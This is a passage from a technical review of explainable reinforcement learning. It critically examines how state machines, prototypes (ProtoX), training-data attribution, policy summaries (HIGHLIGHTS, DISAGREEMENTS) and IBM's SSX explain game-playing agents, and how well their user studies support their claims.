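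Results on the control tasks support the idea that randomness makes observations necessary. Pruning left two decision points in cart-pole and two in Acrobot, where the agent swings a two-part arm up to a target height. The cart-pole machine mostly switched between a state that pushes left and one that pushes right. It changed to pushing right when the pole's velocity passed a positive threshold, a condition a person can test. In LunarLander, 230 of 249 decision points remained, and most of them depended mainly on the distance to the ground. Danesh and colleagues could explain some of these decisions but could not summarize the whole machine.

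The method failed to simplify agents for Atari games with randomness. The machine's states were mostly different from one game to the next, so there was no small set of decision points to examine. Danesh and colleagues suggest that their codes or reductions may be inadequate, or that the networks may store many fixed sequences and use the one closest to their input. They don't have evidence to decide between these explanations.

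### Does the agent work like its machine?

Milani and colleagues object that an agent may act as if it followed the extracted machine without working that way internally. Koul and colleagues have a partial answer, because their modified network does run on the codes inside it. But the original network doesn't, and the two can differ considerably. In Breakout, the original scored 773. Inserting one pair of autoencoders cut this to 32, and further training raised it only to 423. Unlike the original, the modified agent didn't press the button that continues the game after clearing the first board, a rare moment that the autoencoders reconstructed poorly. A machine extracted from the modified agent would include this failure.

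*Program Machine Policy* (2023) uses the same extraction method to show how an agent switches between small readable programs. It also reports that simpler machines come with a larger drop in performance.

Running the network on chosen inputs, instead of only observing it, can fill the blank cells. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) does this for transformers, another kind of network that processes sequences. The algorithm chooses input sequences, records the network's outputs in a table and builds a machine consistent with them. It then looks for a counterexample, a sequence for which the machine and the network give different outputs, and uses it to improve the machine. In the maze, giving the agent a ghost and then two empty screens would be enough to show that it stops. This is harder with Atari agents, whose inputs are images, because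 someone has to create a realistic frame for every step of every sequence.

Much of the later work on extracted machines aims at verification. Carr and colleagues combine the machine with a complete model of the environment and check by computer whether the agent meets a requirement. If it doesn't, they look at how random the machine's critical choices are. If those choices are close to random, they give the machine more memory states. Otherwise, they retrain the network on the cases that failed.

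*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that dividing up the hidden state in this way scales exponentially with the size of the hidden state, which limits the approach to small networks. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by choosing the number of memory states in advance and training a second network to copy the first using only that many. On a network-management problem with 117,000 states, the original network scored −12.56 and a controller with three memory states scored −12.71. One can calculate the controller's value exactly from the model, but has to estimate the network's from simulated runs.

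These controllers aren't easy to read, even with only three memory states, because they are Mealy machines, in which the action depends on the current observation as well as the memory state. In a pursuit problem with 158,000 possible observations, a complete table for three memory states has about 474,000 entries. The number of states reflects how much the controller has to remember, but it is a poor guide to how complicated its decisions are.

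Limiting memory can also change the policy. Hudák and colleagues found that, on a larger obstacle-avoidance problem, their controllers fell further behind the original network as it improved. A copy with continuous memory kept up, so they attribute the gap to the memory limit rather than poor training. A reader who saw only the controller would miss whatever the network used the extra memory for.

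Tappler and Muškardin (2023), in *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics*, cluster the environment states an agent passes through, without using the network's memory, and learn a machine that predicts how the agent's actions lead from one cluster to another. In LunarLander, decisions based on this machine earned at least as much reward as trained networks did. As with OMDT's trees, good performance doesn't make the machine an explanation of any particular network.

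*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) studies the original hidden states instead of turning them into codes. It found that in fully trained agents, the hidden state and the environment together settle into repeating cycles. Different cycles corresponded to different behaviors, and similar behaviors had cycles of similar shape. This suggests that the loops in an extracted machine can reflect something real in the network. But an agent that circles a maze to collect pellets could have a similar cycle to one that circles it to avoid a ghost.

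## Explaining a choice by examples in which the agent acted the same way

Trees, graphs and state machines describe an agent in general terms. Other methods explain a single choice, such as a jump, by showing other moments when the agent jumped. This is useful for agents that play from images, because nobody has to define features like "distance to the ghost" first. But viewers have to work out what the examples have in common, and they may settle on something that didn't affect the agent's choice.

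### How ProtoX learns its examples

Ragodos, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *ProtoX*, explain an agent with a small set of prototypes, which are real game states that represent its typical behavior. ProtoX is a second neural network that learns to imitate the agent by comparing each new state with the prototypes. It needs only recordings of the agent's states and actions (30,000 pairs in the experiments), without access to the agent's network or the game. Training works as follows:

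1. ProtoX trains an encoder, $f$, which turns the latest frames into a list of numbers. It learns from sets of four states: a state $s$, a state $s^+$ close to it in time with the same action, a state $s^-$ close in time with a different action, and a state $s^{--}$ from further away in time.
2. It freezes the encoder and adds a layer, $A$, that can adjust the encoder's output while ProtoX learns to predict the agent's actions.
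3. It learns several prototypes for each action. Training brings each state close to a prototype with the same action and keeps it away from prototypes with other actions.
4. Every 25 passes through the data, it replaces each prototype with the closest real state, so that people can look at it.
5. At the end, it merges duplicate prototypes. In the first level of Super Mario Bros., this reduced 350 prototypes to 17.

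The first step makes this quantity small, together with a standard term for learning to compress images:

$$\max\big(\|f(s)-f(s^+)\|^2-\|f(s)-f(s^-)\|^2+m_1,\,0\big)+\max\big(\|f(s)-f(s^+)\|^2-\|f(s^-)-f(s^{--})\|^2+m_2,\,0\big)$$

The first part is 0 once $s$ is closer to $s^+$ than to $s^-$ by at least the margin $m_1$. The second part is 0 once $s^-$ and $s^{--}$ are at least a margin $m_2$ further apart than $s$ and $s^+$. Ragodos and colleagues call the result visual similarity, but it already depends partly on actions, because $s^+$ must have the same action as $s$.

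To predict the action in a state $x$, ProtoX adds up evidence from all the prototypes $p$:

$$\text{sim}(x,p)=e^{-0.05\,\|Af(x)-p\|},\qquad e^a(x)=\sum_p w^a_p\,\text{sim}(x,p)$$

The weight $w^a_p$ is how strongly prototype $p$ supports action $a$. If $x$ is at a distance of 4 from one jumping prototype and 10 from another, the similarities are 0.82 and 0.61. If both prototypes have a weight of 10 for jumping, together they add about $10 \times (0.82 + 0.61) = 14.3$ to the evidence for jumping. ProtoX predicts the action with the most evidence.

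The table shows how often ProtoX and an ordinary network trained on the same recordings predicted the agent's action. The last column counts only states in which the agent changed its action. These changes are harder to predict because an agent often repeats an action for many frames.

| Game | Prototypes | Ordinary network | ProtoX | ProtoX, when the action changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 33 | 95% | 95% | 84% |
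| Seaquest | 42 | 98% | 96% | 87% |
| Super Mario Bros. 1-1 | 17 | 99% | 93% | 94% |
| Super Mario Bros. 8-3 | 12 | 99% | 95% | 89% |

Using prototypes therefore reduces fidelity only slightly. VIPER's trees reached only 45% in Pong and 31% in Seaquest, but they used features that Ragodos and colleagues extracted from the images, and the choice of features may partly explain the low scores. All the results come from a single training run per game.

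Ragodos and colleagues didn't test ProtoX on people, so it is unclear whether the prototypes help anyone understand an agent. Papers in this field often lack such tests. Only 14 of the 43 papers that Towers (2025) surveyed in *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making* included a study with people.

### Do states with the same action share a scenario?

Ragodos and colleagues want ProtoX to explain why an agent takes the same action in states that look different. They define a scenario as a collection of states in which the agent took the same action "for similar reasons". Their main example is a state in which Mario jumps over a hole. When similarity is measured with the encoder alone, the 30 most similar states also show him jumping over a hole. When it is measured after layer $A$, the most similar states include some in which he jumps over a green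 pipe. They conclude that ProtoX has recognized the hole and the pipe as similar scenarios.

But ProtoX has no information about the agent's reasons. A penalty of $\|A^\top A-I\|^2$ discourages layer $A$ from changing the distances between states. If this penalty were exactly 0, every distance would stay the same, and so would the 30 most similar states. The state with the pipe can move closer to the state with the hole only because other parts of the training reward ProtoX for predicting actions and for placing states near prototypes with the same action. So the two states move closer because the agent jumps in both.

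A jump over a hole and a jump over a pipe may still share a reason. Suppose the agent jumps whenever the ground ahead is blocked or missing. It would keep running if someone filled in the hole or removed the pipe, so "obstacle ahead" would be a good explanation of both jumps.

However, the level has the same layout every time, so the agent could have learned to jump at the hole because of a bush in the background, and at the pipe because of the pipe. It would then still jump if the hole were filled in. If this agent made the same moves as the first one, the recordings would be identical, and ProtoX would learn the same prototypes from them. A viewer would see two obstacles and draw the same conclusion about both agents, but it would be wrong for this one. The jumps also have different purposes, since Mario loses a life if he falls into the hole, while the pipe only stops him.

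In another of the paper's examples, ProtoX explains a jump at a pipe with three prototypes, which show a pipe, a hole, and Mario about to hit a brick with a question mark. Ragodos and colleagues describe these as different scenarios, but ProtoX adds up their evidence. The total of 27.8 for jumping therefore measures how well the prototypes support a jump, not any particular reason for it.

Seaquest is a clearer example of how a viewer can supply the reason. The player controls a submarine that shoots enemies, rescues divers and has to surface for oxygen. Ragodos and colleagues interpret one prototype for the action "up" as going up for oxygen. But in the 60 states most similar to it, the amount of air left varies. If the submarine were going up because it was running out of air, the air should be low in most of them. Oxygen could still be the reason, because ProtoX might not capture the small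 air gauge even if the agent uses it. But the examples don't support this interpretation, which comes from knowing how the game works.

Some Seaquest prototypes show the submarine shooting at nothing. Ragodos and colleagues say the agent is anticipating enemies that have not yet appeared, and they acknowledge that ProtoX can't show this anticipation. An agent that fired whether or not an enemy was coming could produce the same pictures.

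Ragodos and colleagues also used ProtoX to diagnose a Mario agent that never jumps and always runs into the first enemy. ProtoX matched the fatal moment to a prototype from the start of the level, where running right is safe. When they covered parts of that prototype, only covering the sky seemed to change the similarity, so they concluded that the agent looks only at the sky. But ProtoX calculates the similarity, so this experiment shows what ProtoX uses to compare the two states. The agent might run right whatever is on the screen. Testing this would require covering the sky in the agent's own input and seeing whether its action changes.

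### Choosing examples by the network's internal activity

Towers proposes a method that compares the activity inside the agent's network in the current state with its activity in recorded states, finds the closest match and plays a video of what the agent did next. The matching state doesn't need to have the same action. This method could separate the maze states F (food on the right) and G (a ghost coming from the left), where the agent moves right for different reasons, if the network represents them differently. But the activity can include information that doesn't affect the action, so the agent doesn't necessarily act for the same reason in two states with similar activity.

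Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested whether such videos help people recognize what an agent is trying to do. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards: for eating dots, for eating energy pills and ghosts, for surviving, and for losing a life quickly. They then asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from a game state and an explanation. Each person answered four questions for each type of explanation:

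| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video from a similar recorded state | 53.0% |
| Summary of the rewards the agent expects | 34.9% |
| Description of the agent's next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |
| Random guessing | 25% |

People who saw only the next action did barely better than guessing. This is strong evidence that people can't infer an agent's goal from a single action, even in a familiar game. More confident people were less often right when they saw only the next action, but more often right when they saw the videos.

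The videos could still mislead. For the agent that ate dots, 46 answers were "energy pills and ghosts" and only 41 were correct. The study also can't show that comparing internal activity made the videos useful, because no other explanation let people watch the agent play. Videos chosen by matching actions might have worked just as well.

### Tracing a choice back to the training data

Examples can also come from an agent's training data, but these address a different question, which is what in training led to the choice. *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories* (Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) studies offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from recorded play. A trajectory is a recorded sequence of observations, actions and rewards. *TREX* (2026), which develops trajectory explanations for agents with several objectives, notes that a decision typically results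 from a sequence of experiences, so whole trajectories are a more natural unit than single data points.

Deshmukh and colleagues explain a decision in five steps:

1. A network trained on sequences turns each trajectory into a list of numbers, by averaging its outputs for all the observations, actions and rewards.
2. A clustering algorithm groups trajectories with similar lists. Some of the clusters seem to match recognizable behavior, such as falling into lava or refilling oxygen.
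3. The method calculates a summary of the whole dataset, and of the dataset without each cluster.
4. It trains a new agent without each cluster, keeping all other settings the same.
5. For the decision in question, it finds the new agents whose actions differ most from the original agent's. If several are tied, it attributes the decision to the cluster whose removal changed the dataset's summary least.

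Similarity here depends on the activity of the sequence network, which is separate from the agent's network. The sequence network takes observations, actions and rewards as inputs, so trajectories with similar actions can be in different clusters if their observations or rewards differ.

Retraining is a real intervention, and it can show effects that matching examples can't. In a small gridworld, the method attributed a move to the right partly to trajectories that never went near the agent's current position. But the results for Seaquest are hard to interpret. The table shows four of the eight clusters:

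| Removed cluster | Estimated value of the starting state | States with a changed action | Decisions attributed to the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0 | – | – |
| 0 | 50.9 | 92% | 11% |
| 3 | 3.0 | 94% | 3% |
| 5 | 87.3 | 93% | 31% |
| 7 | 89.2 | 92% | 26% |

Removing any cluster changed the action in about nine states out of ten. Seaquest has 18 actions, so two agents that chose at random would differ in 94% of states. The retrained agents therefore agreed with the original hardly more often than chance, but some of the 18 actions have similar effects, so this may exaggerate how differently the agents behaved. If training is this sensitive, removing almost any data might change the action. To check this, one could remove random sets of trajectories of the same size and count how many actions change.

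The attributions also don't match how much each cluster contributed to performance. Removing cluster 3 reduced the estimated value from 86.0 to 3.0, but the method attributed only 3% of decisions to it. It attributed more than half to clusters 5 and 7, and removing either one slightly increased the estimated value. This happens because almost every removal changes the action, so the choice of cluster depends largely on the fifth step, which favors clusters whose removal barely changes the dataset's summary.

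Deshmukh and colleagues also asked 10 people who knew the gridworld to choose the trajectory that best explained an action. On average, 70% of their choices were trajectories the method had selected. This shows that the explanations often seemed reasonable to people, but it doesn't show that those trajectories caused the action.

Two later studies repeated the work. Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024) tested its main claims in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*. One claim is that training on fewer trajectories lowers the estimated value of the starting state, although removing cluster 5 or 7 in Seaquest had raised it. Feng, Bot and colleagues (2024) confirmed in *Reproducibility Study of "Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories"* that the method was effective, but people found its explanations harder to interpret in more complex environments.

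### When removing data changes nothing

If the agent's action stays the same after retraining, the removed data may still have contributed to it. Suppose clusters A and B both contain games in which an agent escapes a ghost by going right. A new agent trained without one cluster can still learn to go right from the other, so the test doesn't detect the influence of either. Only removing both would change the action.

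Deshmukh and colleagues aim to find the smallest set of trajectories whose removal changes the action. That set could include trajectories from several clusters, but their method removes only one cluster at a time. Testing every combination of eight clusters, except removing all eight, would require training 254 agents instead of eight.

A cluster can also influence an agent's preference without changing its choice. Suppose moving right has a Q-value of 5 and moving left has a Q-value of 1. If removing a cluster lowers the Q-value of moving right to 2, the agent still goes right, although the cluster accounted for three quarters of the difference. Comparing Q-values before and after retraining would reveal this. The problem is smaller for robots with continuous actions, such as the half-cheetah, because the method measures how much each action changes.

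### Examples for a viewer who imitates

People can watch only a few clips of an agent, so it matters which ones they see. One approach treats the viewer as a learning program and chooses the clips that would best help that program reconstruct the agent's policy. Some methods assume that viewers use inverse reinforcement learning to infer the agent's goals and then predict its actions from them. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz et al., 2019) introduced a method that assumes viewers use imitation learning, expecting the agent to act in a new state as it did in similar states they have seen.

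Viewers who imitate the agent need different clips from viewers who infer its goals. Suppose viewers see only state F, where there is food on the right and the agent goes right, and must then predict what it does when there is food on the left and nothing on the right. A viewer who imitates has only F to copy, so they predict that the agent will go right. A viewer who infers goals may conclude that the agent wants food and predict that it will go left. A summary for viewers who imitate should therefore include the second state, while a summary for viewers who infer goals could leave it out.

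In simulations, Lage and colleagues found that viewers reconstructed policies less well from clips chosen for a different kind of viewer. In a study with people, participants reconstructed policies differently depending on the context, and matching the clips to their approach could improve their performance. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* (2025) also considers what viewers already believe about the agent. It chooses clips by what viewers would learn from them rather than by comparing the states' inputs, actions or internal activity.

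A viewer who reconstructs every action can still be wrong about the reasons, as with the network that responds only to the ghost's shadow.

A language model can make the same mistake as a human viewer. In Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025), *SySLLM*, software describes each observation and action in words, and a language model summarizes the agent's strategy from 50 games. The model looks for patterns in the inputs and actions, without using the agent's internal activity. One summary reports that an agent turns toward the nearest key or door, "suggesting a straightforward heuristic of minimizing distance to the target". That heuristic is an inference from observed behavior about how the agent makes decisions.

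Admoni and colleagues found that the summaries agreed substantially with those of six experts. Participants preferred the evaluated summaries to video summaries and identified agents at least as accurately with them as with the videos. These results suggest that the summaries describe behavior well, but don't show whether the network calculates distances.

### Agents that look alike in their best moments

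A summary can also give the wrong impression of how good an agent is. HIGHLIGHTS, a widely used method, shows moments in which the choice of action makes a large difference to the Q-value. Amitai and Amir (2022) point out in *I Don't Think So* that two agents may consider the same moments important and act the same way in them. Their summaries would then look alike even if one agent played much worse in the rest of the game.

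Amitai and Amir tested this with Frogger, in which a frog has to cross a busy road and then a river. They trained an expert agent that scored about 110,000 points on average, one with poor vision that scored 55,000, and one with half the expert's training that scored 50,000. They divided 74 people into two groups and asked them to choose the better agent in each of the three possible pairs.

People who saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries struggled to identify the expert as the best agent, even though it scored at least twice as much as the others. Their comments suggest that some thought the expert was indecisive. Amitai and Amir trace this to a single clip in which the frog jumps back and forth between logs. The clip was unrepresentative, but it apparently made the expert look worse than the other agents.

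The other group saw summaries from a new method, DISAGREEMENTS, which compares two agents in the same states:

1. One agent, the leader, plays the game. In every state, the method checks what the other agent would do.
2. If their actions differ, the other agent takes over a copy of the game for a few steps (five in Frogger), and the method records where it ends up. It then returns to the leader's game.
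3. After 10 games, the agents swap roles.
4. The method ranks the disagreements by how different the outcomes are, and shows the top five for each leader as videos with both agents on the screen.

The importance of a disagreement is

$$\big|V(s_L)-V(s_D)\big|$$

where $s_L$ and $s_D$ are the states the leader and the other agent reach after the same number of steps. $V$ is the sum of both agents' estimates of a state's value, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For example, if the agents value $s_L$ at 0.9 and 0.8, and $s_D$ at 0.2 and 0.3, the importance is 1.2. Comparing later states avoids giving much weight to choices that soon lead to the same place, such as overtaking a car on the left or on the right.

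People who saw the disagreements chose the better agent significantly more often in all three pairs. But the two groups were about equally confident, so people who saw the less useful summaries didn't seem to notice that they were less useful.

In a second study, 45 people watched agents drive on a highway and judged which agent cared more about factors such as speed or keeping its distance. The advantage of DISAGREEMENTS over HIGHLIGHTS was much less clear in this study. DISAGREEMENTS did significantly better for one pair of agents, mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of one agent happened to show it only in the bottom lane. In another comparison, DISAGREEMENTS seemed to do worse on one question because its clips showed an agent with no cars ahead, which made the agent look less careful about distance than it was.

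DISAGREEMENTS shows where agents act differently, so it can't distinguish two agents that act the same way for different reasons, such as one that runs from ghosts and one that runs from their shadows.

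## The Pac-Man study comparing action groups with intermediate goals

Luss and colleagues group states by where the agent tends to go next, rather than by its actions. Their method, Strategic State eXplanation (SSX), divides a game into regions and marks the states through which the agent usually leaves each one. They interpret these states as intermediate goals, such as the door of a room. In their study with a small version of Pac-Man, people recognized an agent's goal more often from SSX's explanations than from VIPER's action groups. This shows that SSX's display worked better, but it is much weaker evidence that the grouping rule made the difference.

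### How SSX finds intermediate goals

SSX starts with $f(s,s')$, the probability that an agent following its policy goes from state $s$ to state $s'$ in one step. The probability of a longer path is the product of its steps' probabilities. For example, two steps with probability 0.9 each give 0.81, so a detour through a third state can be more likely than a direct step with probability 0.5. SSX gives each step a length of $-\log f(s,s')$, which turns the product into a sum, so a standard shortest-path algorithm can find the most likely path between any two states.

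SSX next sorts the states into groups, which Luss and colleagues call meta-states. For this, it counts how many of the paths that leave a group $\Phi$ pass through each state $s$:

$$C(s,\Phi)=\sum_{s'\in\Phi,\;s'\neq s}\ \sum_{s''\notin\Phi}\mathbb 1\big[s\in T(s',s'')\big]$$

The set $T(s',s'')$ contains the states on the most likely path from $s'$ to $s''$. Suppose a room has 10 cells, one of which is the only door, and there are 20 cells outside it. The door is then on all 9 × 20 = 180 of the most likely paths from the other cells in the room to the cells outside.

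SSX looks for the groups that minimize

$$\sum_{\Phi}\sum_{s\in\Phi}\Big[\|x_s-c_\Phi\|^2-\eta\,C(s,\Phi)\Big]$$

Here $x_s$ is a list of numbers describing how state $s$ is connected to the others, and $c_\Phi$ is the average of these lists over the group. SSX gets the lists from spectral clustering, a technique that gives similar lists to states that are well connected to each other. The first term therefore keeps states together if the agent is likely to go from one to the other. The second term favors putting a state in a group if many paths out of the group pass through that state, and $\eta$ sets its weight.

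SSX begins with random groups, moves each state to the group where its cost is lowest, recalculates the averages and repeats until the total cost hardly changes. Luss and colleagues argue that this process must converge because the total falls in every round. But moving one state also changes the counts for others, and their argument doesn't rule out that this could raise the total.

Finally, SSX selects strategic states $g_1,\dots,g_m$ in each group by maximizing

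$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}C(g_i,\Phi)-\lambda\sum_{i<j}\max\big(\Gamma(g_i,g_j),\,\Gamma(g_j,g_i)\big)$$

The first term favors states on many paths out of the group. The second should favor states that are far apart. SSX adds one state at a time, always the one that improves the total most. If a group contains the agent's final goal, SSX uses that goal as the strategic state without searching, so SSX must be given the goal in advance.

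Luss and colleagues call $\Gamma$ the "value" of the most likely path, which could mean the path's probability or its length. The formula favors distant states only if $\Gamma$ is a probability. If every step has a probability of 0.5, then $\Gamma$ is 0.5 for neighbors and 0.03 for states five steps apart, so neighbors get the larger penalty. If $\Gamma$ is a length, the values are 0.69 and 3.47, and the formula favors neighbors. IBM's patent application, quoted in Prosecution Insights' *Understanding Reinforcement Learning Policies by Identifying Strategic States*, describes favoring states that are further apart, which supports reading $\Gamma$ as a probability.

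On that reading, however, the second term had almost no effect in the Pac-Man game. Luss and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1 and used five strategic states, which means the penalty for adding the fifth state was at most 0.4. Path counts are whole numbers, so the penalty could break ties but could not outweigh a difference of even one path.

SSX can't consider every state in a large game, so it uses only those within $N$ moves of a starting state. With five possible actions per move, eight moves allow up to 390,625 sequences. Luss and colleagues found that the number of states in their Pac-Man game grew more like it would with two or three actions per move, which would give between 256 and 6,561. Many sequences lead to the same state because Pac-Man and the ghost often go back and forth. The main text gives $N$ as 8, but the appendix gives it as 6.

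### Four rooms and a locked door

On the Four Rooms grid, with the goal in the upper right corner, SSX's groups nearly matched the rooms, and its strategic states marked the doors. In each of the two rooms next to the goal room, SSX first selected the door leading directly there. VIPER, which fits a decision tree to the agent's actions, produced one group for each direction of movement, and these were scattered across the rooms. The compressed states of Abel and colleagues, which also depend on the agent's actions, were scattered too.

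Luss and colleagues grant that action groups are precise but consider them too detailed for people to see the overall strategy. SSX's picture is easier to describe, because "go to the door" covers a whole room, while a list of the cells where the agent goes up is hard to remember. But VIPER's picture shows the agent's next move in every cell, whereas with SSX a reader has to work out the move from the position of the door. Luss and colleagues suggest adding directions such as "two steps up and three steps right", which would restore some of this information.

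Some of the scatter probably comes from the game rather than from grouping by action. In the lower left room, for example, cells where the agent goes up interrupt groups of cells where it goes right. The goal is up and to the right, so both moves are often equally good, and the pattern depends on how the policy breaks ties. A policy that always chose "up" in a tie would reach the goal just as quickly and could have much tidier action groups.

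Luss and colleagues also used settings that gave four groups. They say they chose the number of groups to suit human understanding, so the match with the four rooms is partly a result of that choice. SSX still achieved something by finding the boundaries without a map of the rooms.

They then tried SSX on Door-Key, where an agent must go through a door to reach a goal. They trained one policy with a locked door and another with an unlocked one, and used states within six moves. For the locked door, the strategic states showed the agent looking for the key, picking it up and opening the door. For the unlocked door, they showed the agent facing the door, going through it and moving toward the goal.

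One of these explanations is hard to interpret. In its strategic state, the agent faces the unlocked door, although moving closer seems a more natural goal. Luss and colleagues suggest that the policy may break down the task by having the agent face the door from within a certain distance, and they note that SSX explains the policy, not human intuition. But the state could be on many paths just because the agent has to turn toward the door before it can walk through it.

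### Eat or hunt?

For their user study, Luss and colleagues trained two neural networks to play Minipacman on a 10-by-7 board with one ghost and one pill. The EAT agent's goal was to eat all the food, and the HUNT agent's was to eat the ghost, which is possible only after eating the pill. Participants saw an explanation and chose whether it described EAT or HUNT, or was "Unclear". Each person answered ten questions with SSX explanations and ten with VIPER explanations, each set split evenly between the two agents.

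The participants had technical backgrounds but weren't necessarily AI experts. Luss and colleagues received 37 responses and removed five that were probably repeat submissions, leaving 32. People identified the agent correctly more often with SSX than with VIPER, and a difference this large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.01). They marked fewer than 5% of SSX's explanations as "Unclear", compared with more than 25% of VIPER's. They also rated SSX higher for completeness, sufficiency, satisfaction and ease of understanding.

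The "Unclear" answers may account for much of the difference in accuracy. Suppose people were right 80% of the time with both methods whenever they chose EAT or HUNT. If they marked 5% of SSX's explanations and 25% of VIPER's as "Unclear", and these counted as wrong, their overall accuracy would be 76% with SSX and 60% with VIPER. SSX would still have an advantage, because an explanation that people can't interpret is of little use to them. But VIPER's explanations would be more often uninformative than SSX's, not more often misleading.

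The significance test also accounts for variation between people better than variation between examples. All participants judged explanations of the same two agents, with only five questions per agent for each method. A few unusually clear or confusing examples could have affected everyone in the same way.

### What the participants saw

Luss and colleagues conjecture that people understood SSX better because its groups are more intuitive and its strategic states are goals that people can follow. However, the two displays differed in much more than how they grouped states:

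| | SSX | VIPER |
|---|---|---|
| Game positions | Rows of complete boards | Separate boards with the possible locations of Pac-Man, the ghost and the pill |
| Food | Visible, with eaten food in a different color | No board for food |
| Agent's target | Last board in each row, on a pink background | None |
| Rules | None needed to read the boards | Five rules from the tree |

The missing food is a serious problem, because participants had to recognize an agent whose goal was to eat it. The study's instructions explain the colors for food and eaten food only for SSX. With SSX, people could compare the boards in a row and see food disappear. With VIPER, they had to infer that the agent was trying to eat food from where the other things on the board were, or from the rules.

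The instructions also told participants that the pink board was the target state, so SSX's display, unlike VIPER's, showed where the agent was going. A group of states with the same action could also be shown with a target board, such as the position the agent most often reaches a few moves later.

Luss and colleagues designed the VIPER display themselves to make the comparison fair, since VIPER normally produces only a tree. Their display is probably easier to read than text rules alone. But they were promoting their own method, and nobody who works on decision trees checked whether the display made the best use of VIPER. They also wrote the practice examples, which included the reasoning someone might use to choose an answer.

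A better test of the grouping rule would use complete boards for both methods. One version could show states from the same SSX group, and another could show states with the same action. Both would use the same number of boards and the same colors. A third version could keep SSX's groups but choose the pink board at random. If people did as well with the third version as with the first, the strategic states wouldn't be what helped them.

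The question also suited SSX, because the study asked about the agent's overall goal and VIPER's tree predicts only the next action. Towers and colleagues found with four Ms. Pac-Man agents that people who see only the next action identify the agent's goal barely better than by guessing. VIPER might have done better if Luss and colleagues had asked which way Pac-Man would move. Still, the goal is an important part of why an agent acts, and people who want to know the goal have good reason to prefer SSX's display to this version of VIPER's.

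With only two possible goals, people could also choose the right answer from a single clue. The HUNT agent needed the pill, while the EAT agent received a negative reward for eating it. The instructions said that the pill didn't count as food, but didn't mention the negative reward. Even so, anyone who saw Pac-Man eat the pill could reasonably choose HUNT without understanding anything else about the agent. EAT would be harder to distinguish from an agent whose only goal is survival, because both avoid the ghost.

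### A busy state isn't necessarily a goal

SSX selects states that are on many paths, but such a state isn't necessarily a goal. An agent leaving a room has to use the door whether it is looking for food, running from a ghost or wandering at random. Luss and colleagues distinguish their strategic states from bottlenecks, which other researchers find by simulating random movement, but in Four Rooms the doors would be both strategic states and bottlenecks.

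The Four Rooms policy is a table that gives an action for each cell, and the agent's position is its only input. Luss and colleagues calculated it with a planning method that took the walls into account. The doors therefore explain why planning produced these actions, but the finished policy doesn't respond to them, so the agent would keep walking into a door if someone blocked it.

Like an action group, a strategic state can combine several purposes. Suppose an agent in a maze goes through the same junction to reach food and to escape from ghosts. SSX would mark the junction, and a viewer might conclude that the junction is the agent's goal. In both cases, the explanation would correctly show the route but not the reason for taking it.

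The count can rank a rarely used exit above a common one, because every path counts equally, however unlikely. Suppose a group has two exits and five other states. The agent takes exit A, which leads to three states, 95% of the time, and exit B, which leads to a corridor of 30 states, 5% of the time. If the agent never turns back after reaching an exit, A is on 5 × 3 = 15 paths and B is on 5 × 30 = 150. Luss and colleagues mention adding up the paths' probabilities instead. If the rest of each route is certain, A would then score 14.25 and B 7.5, which matches the agent's behavior much better.

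Neither version can show which inputs the policy depends on. SSX uses only the probabilities of moving between states, so two policies with the same probabilities get the same explanation. Like a decision tree, it can't distinguish an agent that flees ghosts from one that flees their shadows.

Luss and colleagues describe a Pong agent that stays near the bottom of the screen while the ball travels toward a wall. They say this makes sense because the agent can wait to see where its opponent goes before deciding how to hit the ball. SSX supports the claim that the agent stays near the bottom, but it doesn't show whether the agent is waiting for information about the opponent. Luss and colleagues could have tested that by moving the opponent's paddle.

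### How stable are the intermediate goals?

Luss and colleagues tested whether SSX's strategic states depend on the size of the region it considers. They ran it on HUNT with $N$ between 3 and 6, and measured how far Pac-Man moved in the main strategic state when $N$ changed. The average distances, in squares, were:

| | $N=4$ | $N=5$ | $N=6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $N=3$ | 0.70 | 0.92 | 1.14 |
| $N=4$ | – | 0.85 | 0.78 |
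| $N=5$ | – | – | 1.29 |

They say that the distance generally grows with the difference in $N$. But the largest distance is between $N=5$ and $N=6$, so there is no sign that the result stabilizes as the region grows. The distances are small in absolute terms, but Pac-Man can't get far in three to six moves. A comparison with randomly chosen states from the same regions would show whether SSX's choices are unusually stable.

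In another test, Luss and colleagues removed three random pieces of food from the starting board. Pac-Man's position in the strategic state changed by 0.63 squares on average. They treat this as evidence of stability, but an agent whose goal is to eat food should sometimes change where it goes when food is removed. Making the same change for EAT and HUNT and comparing the effects would have directly tested whether food influences each agent.

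Luss and colleagues call the test with different values of $N$ a measure of faithfulness, but an explanation can give the same wrong reason for every value of $N$.

Saulières classifies SSX with four other methods that explain an action by the sequence of states and actions expected to follow it, and puts VIPER among the methods that make a readable copy of a whole policy. This fits the view that SSX and VIPER answer different questions. IBM applied for a patent on SSX in 2022. According to Prosecution Insights, the examiner rejected all 20 claims, partly because a person could carry out the main steps mentally or with pen and paper, but the rejection wasn't final.

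### Important moments instead of intermediate goals

Luss and colleagues also compared SSX with an idea from Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, who choose moments in which a mistake would be costly. HIGHLIGHTS scores the importance of a state by the difference between its highest and lowest Q-values:

$$I(s)=\max_a Q^\pi(s,a)-\min_a Q^\pi(s,a)$$

For an agent that always takes the best action, this equals the weight VIPER uses to sample states, so the maze states F (food on the right) and G (a ghost coming from the left) again score 1 and 10.

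As the agent plays, HIGHLIGHTS keeps the most important moments and the steps around them. Amir and Amir used 50 simulated games and made five clips of 40 steps each. They also developed a version that avoids similar clips. It compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and replaces the old state only if the new one is more important.

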